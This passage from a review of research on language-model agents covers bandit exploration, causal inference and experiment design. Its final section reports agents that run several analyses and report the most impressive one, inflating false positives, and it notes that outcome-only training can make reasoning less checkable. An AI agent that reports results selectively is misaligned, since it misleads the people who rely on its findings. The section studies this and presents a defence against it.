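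*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment. The prompt paired many words with numbers. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the researchers scored only the latest addition, not the total carried over. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history made them less accurate too.

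This differs from the error with the boxes because the prompt contained everything the model needed for the task. But the history could still be evidence of what kind of writer had produced it. In ordinary text, a page with many wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them. A model that treats its own earlier wrong answers as evidence about the writer will therefore make more mistakes, but so would a model that simply copied the pattern.

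Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They had been trained to think with reinforcement learning, which fits the argument by Douglas and colleagues. However, these models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and removing the history helped the non-thinking models too. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of not referring to earlier answers.

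In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found behaviour closer to the slot machine example. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a record of random choices among ten buttons, with one button repeated up to 100 times. After many repetitions, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest (27 billion) chose it 14% of the time.

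Training the smallest model on its own actions with reinforcement learning reduced this habit but did not remove it. The share of such choices fell from 70% to 35% when the record contained at most ten repetitions, but it remained high after many repetitions.

None of these experiments asked a model what it believed after an uninformed choice of its own. Researchers could give a model two versions of the same record, one in which an informed expert opened box 1 and one in which the model picked it at random, and ask how likely the prize is. A current model would probably pass if the prompt made the difference explicit. A harder test would be a long task in which the agent has to guess the cause of a fault early on. Researchers could then check whether it later treats the guess as established.

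### Trying options or using the best one so far

An agent that reads its record correctly still has to decide what to do next. The usual model of this decision is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with choosing the best option every time. Every poor choice adds to this regret, unlike in an experiment where only the final answer counts.

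Suppose a clinic has a treatment that helps 60% of patients and a new one it knows nothing about, so any success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The new treatment's expected success rate is 50%, so trying it on one patient means 0.1 fewer recoveries on average. If that patient recovers, which has a probability of 1/2, the expected rate rises to 2/3. The clinic can then switch to the new treatment and gain an average of 0.067 recoveries for each later patient. If the first patient doesn't recover, the clinic returns to the old treatment.

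On average, the trial therefore adds 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.033 recoveries per later patient. This gain outweighs the expected loss from the trial itself if more than three patients follow. A greedy agent, which always picks the option that currently looks best, would never try the new treatment.

Directed exploration favors uncertain options. The best-known method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each option's average reward, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that option more often. Random exploration leaves part of the choice to chance. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent randomly draws a guess about which option is best from its current beliefs and acts on it. If the slot machine model treats its own pulls as interventions, it follows Thompson sampling, except that it also copies the expert's occasional wrong pulls.

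### Settling too early

Schmied and colleagues gave the Gemma 2 models 64 bandit problems, each with ten options and 50 choices. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest tried 40% of the options on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. They usually stopped trying new options after about ten choices and stayed with the best one they had found. Since nothing distinguished the options beforehand, even the larger models would have left the best one untried in about a third of the problems.

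The most effective remedy was to make the model try every option once at the start. The largest model then did almost as well as UCB, so it could use the information once it had it. (Settling early also leaves few cases for comparison, which is one source of the illusion of causality.)

However, greedy choices are not always mistakes. With 20 options and the same 50 choices, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short test, but an agent with only 50 choices has no reason to explore as if it had thousands. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) argues more generally that a greedy agent loses a lot when it gets stuck on a bad option, while an exploring agent loses a smaller amount throughout, and that over a short period the exploring agent can lose more.

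Making a model's output more random is not a good substitute for exploration. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models with two options chose rigidly and learned slowly, and that raising the temperature changed their behaviour mostly superficially. In one of its two tasks, both options gave a reward 25% of the time, so choosing rigidly did not lower the expected reward. In the other, the options gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time.

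### Stating the right rule and not following it

Schmied and colleagues also asked the largest Gemma 2 model to write out the UCB method, calculate the score of each option and then choose. It identified the option with the highest score in 87% of cases. Yet in those cases it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the greedy choice, the highest-scoring option among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

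By this definition, the greedy choice can differ from the correct one only while some option is still untried. Most of the gap therefore comes from a tendency to avoid untried options, even when the model's own calculation favours one, rather than from a general inability to act on a calculation. For a smaller model, getting the calculation right is the bigger problem. In a similar test in *PaperGuide* (2026), Qwen 2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and acted accordingly in 41.6% of those.

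Reinforcement learning on bandit problems lowered the regret of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. It also increased the share of options tried by the smallest model by 12 percentage points. Adding a training bonus for trying each new option helped more, raising the share from 50% to 70%. Lower regret doesn't necessarily mean better exploration, though. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) links the gains from such training mainly to more sophisticated ways of exploiting what the model already knows.

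### How people explore

People combine directed and random exploration. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models from 2024 and 2025 on two bandit tasks. The human data came from earlier studies, with 45 people in the simple task and 31 in the harder one.

The simple task had two options with fixed average rewards and ten choices per game. People chose the option with the better average so far 89% of the time, and the models did so 84% to 96% of the time. Average regret differed by no more than about one poor choice per game. Models that reasoned before choosing explored in a more directed and less random way, as people do. With more reasoning, o3-mini favored the less certain option more strongly than people did, but a second analysis found that it settled on one option too early.

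In the harder task, the rewards of four options drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that was poor at the start could later become the best. People had the lowest regret, ahead of every model and of standard methods such as UCB. To describe their choices, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula that scores each option as

estimated reward + φ × uncertainty + ρ (if it was also the previous choice)

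On a reward scale of roughly 0 to 100, people had a φ of about 0.9, meaning they favoured options they were unsure about, and a ρ of about 5.4, meaning they also tended to repeat their last choice. The models without a built-in thinking mode had a negative φ, meaning they avoided uncertain options. Reasoning raised φ closer to zero or above it, but never near the human level.

Reasoning also substantially reduced the models' regret. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 performed nearly as well as people. The comparison with UCB is somewhat unfair because UCB assumes that rewards stay the same. The models had one advantage over people, because in every round they received a written list of all earlier choices and rewards.

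People also did better at gathering evidence in a task where only the final answer counted. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave players four buttons. One button produced red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the button that favoured red. The 46 people and the best model, GPT-5-mini, were each right in about 61% of games. A perfect player would be right in 67.8%.

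Several reasoning models drew conclusions from their presses at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to press. More reasoning cut the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut the losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0.

The best plan in this game is to keep pressing the button that currently seems most likely. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of its earlier observations. That is the opposite of settling too early, so telling models to explore more would not help in every task.

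### Stronger models

Some agents in 2026 still commit to an option before exploring enough. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times between two other agents to give a task to. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. Agents showed the same fault in pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), so the organisers required at least 48 hours of exploration before agents could begin writing their papers. The paper still lists committing too quickly to unpromising approaches among the agents' failures.

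The names of the options can also discourage exploration. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the names gave either helpful or misleading hints about which option was best. With five options and misleading names, Qwen3-32B tried only 1.1 options on average in nine turns. Its regret, where 0 is perfect, was 0.97 with misleading names and 0.06 with helpful ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 0.60 and 0.09. Trusting a name is reasonable when there is no other information, but these models did too little to test whether the names were accurate.

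Strong models can explore well when told to. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.5 in three environments without a task and told it to find out as much as it could in 100 steps. The model reached between 82.5% and 96.8% of the checkpoints, and exploring first raised its success on later tasks by 6 to 12 percentage points. Other agents may therefore commit early partly because of how users set the task.

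Trying more options is also not enough by itself. In Karim and Keon's protein search, three models with little or no reasoning fell short of the best possible variant by almost the same amount, but for different reasons.

| | Share of repeated measurements | Lost by not trying better variants | Lost by picking the wrong one of those tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 |
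| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro found better variants than the others but lost the advantage when it had to pick one.

### When an inclination is evidence

An agent's inclination can be informative even though its final choice is not. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a casino with two machines. Gamblers who follow their own inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. If someone assigns the machines at random, gamblers win 30% of the time on either. The win rates differ because hidden circumstances affect both which machine a gambler wants to play and which one will pay.

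An ordinary bandit method finds two equally good machines and can't do better than 30%. But suppose half the gamblers are inclined towards each machine. The 30% for a machine is then the average of 15% for those who wanted to play it and 45% for those who wanted the other one:

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30

Gamblers who notice which machine they want to play, and then play the other one, will win 45% of the time.

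With the two boxes, the model chose at random, so its choice carried no information about the prize. In the casino, a hidden cause affects both the gambler's inclination and the result, so the gambler can learn from the inclination, although the final choice is still an intervention. An agent could use this by writing down what it is inclined to do, sometimes doing something else, and keeping separate records for each inclination. No published study seems to have tested language models on such a problem.

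## Training models for the task or handing the estimate to a statistical program

Written procedures, purchase caps and prompts for eliminating hypotheses improve an agent without changing its underlying model. Developers can also train the model further on causal tasks, or use it to suggest causal links and do the statistics with an ordinary program.

Researchers disagree about whether training can help. Language models learn mostly from passive data, meaning records of events they took no part in. Some researchers, including those who made the causal parrots argument, doubt that such data can teach a model anything general about interventions.

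### An impossibility argument

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, state the doubt as a theorem. The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning (training on correct answers), direct preference optimisation (DPO, training on pairs of better and worse answers), and examples in the prompt. In their main test, Corr2Cause, the model gets a list of which variables are correlated or independent and must decide whether a causal claim holds in every graph that fits the list.

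The theorem assumes that the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and that training can change the weights only within a limit B. The features have a maximum size κ. If the texts containing the right and wrong answers have nearly the same features, with δ measuring how far they are from identical, then

score of right answer − score of wrong answer ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

With B = 10 and κ = 1, the gap is at most 2 when δ is 0.02, and at most 0.2 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because the description gets longer while the part that distinguishes the answers does not. If so, a model that needs a gap of fixed size must fail on large graphs.

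The inequality is correct, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Fixed features describe a network in the "lazy" regime, where training hardly changes its internal representations. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that a network can escape the limit by leaving this regime, and they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning stays in it. Even a small gap is also enough to choose correctly, as long as the right answer always scores higher.

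The inequality also applies beyond causal questions. The two texts are the same question followed by different answers, so a short answer to a question about any long document would face the same limit.

The same objection applies to the paper's remedy, A-CBO. It prompts an untrained model with small questions, such as whether C changes if somebody sets A, and a separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. But every small question comes with the same long description, and the paper asserts but does not derive that the answers "yes" and "no" stay far enough apart.

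The A-CBO paper's leading example compares the chain A→B→C with the common cause A←B→C. These graphs imply the same independencies, so no method can distinguish them using observations alone. An experiment on A could, but A-CBO runs no experiments. Its "interventions" are questions to a language model, which receives no new data from the system.

The theorem about A-CBO's speed is wrong as stated. For 50 candidate graphs and a 1% error rate, it implies at least a 50% chance of success after one question. But one yes-or-no answer can lead to at most two different choices among the 50, and telling all 50 apart takes at least six questions.

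The procedure improved results on Corr2Cause, raising GLM-5.1's F1 score from 34 to 93. A small model fine-tuned on the task scored 92. Breaking the problem into small questions evidently helps, much as writing out the graph first helped GPT-4o with stories. The results on graphs of 7 to 24 variables are less informative, because the correct answer to all 18,000 test questions was "no" and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. A-CBO got 83% or 86% of them right (the paper gives both figures), and a fine-tuned model got 52%.

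### Learning to experiment by imitation

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model can learn a strategy for experimenting from passive data. For example, the data might show an expert who sets each variable in turn, watches what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal. A model that imitates the experiments in a new system will collect the same evidence the expert would. It then only has to predict what the expert would do with that evidence, which is an ordinary learning problem.

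The argument depends on distinguishing passive data from observational data. A paper about an experiment contains interventional data, even though its readers receive that data passively.

To test the argument, Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer purely by having it imitate an expert on systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. In training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was either the best variable to set to raise E or lay on the path from the best variable to E. The transformer set each variable once and then had to make E as large as possible. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations.

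The agent also learned to adapt its experiments. When a cue marked which five of a system's ten variables mattered, the agent tested only those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each game, one property (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which property it was. It received four worked examples, in which only two of the properties mattered. It could then solve games where the third one mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

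These successes required records of an expert intervening, and a model that could itself intervene on the new system at test time rather than only observe it. Everything the expert used came from experiments in the record, so the model avoided the self-delusion of the model with the two boxes, which had imitated an expert who already knew where the prize was. The systems were small and had no feedback loops, so the results may not extend to more complicated ones.

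The two papers' narrow claims are compatible. Roy and Parbhoo's theorem concerns choosing between graphs from a description of observations, while Lampinen and colleagues' imitation-trained agent collected new data that could tell the graphs apart. But Roy and Parbhoo also claim that something outside the network has to make the final choice. The agent is a counterexample, because the network itself inferred which variable to set.

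### Training on causal questions with checkable answers

When a program can calculate the right answer, developers can train a model with reinforcement learning by rewarding correct answers. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, compared this with other methods on a 14-billion-parameter model. For each of their 3,500 generated questions, the model is given the causal links and the necessary probabilities, and must calculate the size of an effect to four decimal places.

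All versions started with a short round of supervised training, which raised accuracy on CaLM, an existing benchmark, from 27% to 51%. The table shows the results after further training.

| | Correct on CaLM (%) |
|---|---|
| Short supervised training only | 51.0 |
| DPO on pairs of good and bad solutions | 52.4 |
| More supervised training on worked solutions | 70.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 93.5 |
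| OpenAI o3, without special training | 55.4 |

Reinforcement learning clearly worked best. With reworded questions, the two versions trained by reinforcement learning still averaged 85.7%.

The comparison with o3 is less convincing because the training questions were constructed in the same way as CaLM's. The paper's main example also has the wrong reference answer. "Appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion. The question is whether high appearance would have been more likely in the low-congestion cases if congestion had been high. The correct answer is no, because the probability would have been about 38 percentage points lower, but the reference answer is "yes", with an effect of +0.3847.

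If CaLM uses the same convention, it penalises correct reasoning on such questions, and models trained on it learn the convention. The convention might explain why o3 scored 30% on this type of question but 84% on average effects. Format may also have affected scores, since the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0% on four of the seven types.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. They trained Qwen2.5 models on complete causal models of ten yes-or-no variables. For models with 7 billion parameters or more, reinforcement learning worked better than supervised training on observation and intervention questions, and reduced errors such as confusing observation with intervention. It didn't help the 3-billion-parameter model, which could rarely carry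 out the calculation and, after training, stopped attempting it step by step. When trained and tested on "what if" questions, models of every size did worse with reinforcement learning than with supervised training.

Part of the advantage comes from written reasoning, which the supervised models couldn't use because they had to answer directly. A 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned without extra training beat one trained to answer directly.

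Training that rewards only the final answer can make a model's written reasoning less useful to someone checking it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), such training reduced the reasoning's influence on the answer in 19 of 40 general reasoning tasks and made the reasoning less verifiable in 17.

This training is most useful when a small model has to answer many questions of a known type and can't run code. An agent that can run code can leave the arithmetic to a program. Either way, someone still has to choose the right graph, because the training questions supply it and so give the model no practice in choosing one.

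### Training a model to choose interventions

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, train a small language model to pick experiments. The graph is known, and the task is to learn the equation for each variable. At every step:

1. The language model proposes four interventions.
2. A program tries each on the system and measures how much the data improve a copy of the current equations.
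3. The program carries out the best one and updates the equations.
4. The best and worst proposals become a preference pair for training the language model.

The training uses preferences between proposed experiments because experiments become less informative as the equations improve. The average gain fell about 500-fold during training, which makes its size a poor reward, but the ranking of the proposals stayed fairly stable.

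In a system with five variables, the equations for two of them were

- X2 = 2 × X1 + 1 + noise
- X3 = 0.5 × X1 − X2 + sin(X2) + noise

In observations, X1 almost determines X2, so it is hard to tell which of them is affecting X3. Setting X2 directly breaks the connection between X1 and X2. The trained model made 99.8% of its interventions on these two variables, compared with 40% for random choice. Its equations had a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method for choosing experiments and 2.21 for random choice. However, in one of the five runs the model failed to learn the equation linking the other two variables.

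The comparison counts only the interventions carried out in step 3, although in a laboratory the four trials in step 2 would be real experiments too. The extra trials alone don't explain the improvement, because random proposals that went through the same selection had an error of 2.10. Cooper and Velasquez suggest that four random proposals have only about a 10% chance of including a useful one. But the chance that at least one of them targets X1 or X2 is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%, so poor choices of value would have to account for most of the failure.

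With 30 variables, the lowest error during training averaged 1.95 over three runs, compared with 5.80 for random choice. The error at the end of training averaged 4.13 (standard deviation 3.61), so a user would need a way to recognise when the equations were most accurate.

This approach suits a system with a trusted graph and a practice simulator that takes little compute to run. According to Cooper and Velasquez's analysis, a reversed arrow in the graph would be the most harmful error, and no choice of experiments could correct it. They also trained the model on the system it was investigating, so it is unclear whether its strategy would work on a new one.

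### Letting the model propose and a program decide

Wei, Zhang and colleagues' *AgentCBO* (2026) searches for the intervention that minimizes an outcome when the causal graph is unknown. The language model proposes which variables affect which others, but it never chooses an experiment. The PC algorithm also looks for links in 100 observations. Later steps can change only the links that remain uncertain, and only if the change improves the fit to the data. A fixed rule then determines whether the new graph replaces the old one.

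A statistical optimiser then uses the graph to decide which sets of variables are worth trying and to make a first estimate of the effects of changing them. It picks the intervention with the largest expected improvement per variable changed, and updates its estimates from the result. Errors in the graph don't affect the next choice unless they change the candidate sets or the first estimates.

The table gives the average of the lowest outcomes reached in 50 steps on four of the ten test systems. Lower is better.

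| | No graph | Graph from data alone | Language model added | Language model, descriptions shuffled | True graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompleteGraph | −0.01 | −2.13 | −2.50 | −1.97 | −2.48 |
| PSAGraph | 5.40 | 5.35 | 5.18 | 5.24 | 5.19 |
| PredatorPrey | −2.28 | −2.17 | −2.31 | −2.20 | −2.21 |
| PISHCATGraph | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Adding the language model improved the average on eight of the ten systems, but often only slightly. The difference on CompleteGraph could be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs. With the descriptions of the variables shuffled, the method did at least as well on five of the ten, so the model's knowledge of the subject was not the only source of the gain. On a larger system with 37 variables, the language model helped in all ten runs when Wei and colleagues turned off a safeguard that restores missing candidates, but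 made no difference when the safeguard was on.

When later steps refined the graph, the result on CompleteGraph improved to −3.57, much better than the result with the true graph. CompleteGraph has a hidden confounder, so the refined graph did not fully describe the causes. It helped by reducing the number of options. In one run, the number of candidate sets fell from seven to four, and the optimiser then used most of its interventions on the best pair of variables.

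Narrowing the options can also exclude the best intervention if the graph contains an error. When Wei and colleagues inserted a bad graph in another system, the fixed rule rejected it and results did not get worse, but without the rule all ten runs did.

This division of labour is preferable when experiments are expensive, the outcome is a single number, and the language model may provide useful information about the variables. If it has none to provide, the PC algorithm and the optimiser can work without it.

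### Fixing the analysis before seeing the data

Handing the calculation to a program doesn't prevent an agent from trying several analyses and reporting the most impressive one. As described in the section on budgets, such selective reporting roughly doubled the rate of false positives in experiments where the treatment did nothing. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* proposes a rule, Lock Before Reveal, under which the agent must commit to an analysis of each batch of data before seeing the results. It can use those results to improve the analysis of later batches only.

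The agent's job in that study is to find facts recorded before the treatment that predict the outcome, such as a customer's past purchases. A program uses them to forecast each person's outcome with treatment (m1) and without it (m0). If a coin flip decides who gets treated, each person contributes

- if treated: m1 − m0 + 2 × (outcome − m1)
- if untreated: m1 − m0 − 2 × (outcome − m0)

Bad forecasts make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Suppose a patient would score 7 with the treatment and 5 without it, so the true effect is 2. If both scores are forecast perfectly, the estimate is 2 whichever way the coin lands. If both are forecast as 4, the estimate is 6 when the patient is treated and −2 when not, which still averages 2.

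This no longer holds if the agent picks the forecast after seeing the result. An agent that always prefers the larger estimate will use the poor forecast for a treated patient, which gives 6, and the perfect forecast for an untreated patient, which gives 2. The average is then 4, twice the true effect. Choosing the forecast before seeing the result prevents this error, no matter how the agent searches for forecasts.

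The rule lowered the overall false positive rate to 6.8%. The models' first analyses, before any search, had a rate of 7.5%, so the remaining excess over 5% doesn't come from the search.

The usual alternative is to set some data aside for the search and use the rest for the estimate. With three of ten batches set aside, the confidence intervals were 3.5% wider on average than with no adjustment. Lock Before Reveal uses every batch for the estimate, and its intervals were 15% narrower than with no adjustment. They contained the true effect 93.5% of the time, against a target of 95%.

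The rule suits a randomised experiment whose results an agent can receive in batches. It requires known treatment probabilities. Its confidence intervals are valid only for large samples and a stopping point chosen in advance, so an agent that stops at the first significant result will still produce too many false positives. The software also has to enforce the rule. When the researchers took the analyses proposed under it, reran them on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the false positive rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model.

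Lock Before Reveal does not protect against confounding. If the hospital's manager had decided in advance to compare all treated patients with all untreated ones, the answer would still have been −0.14.
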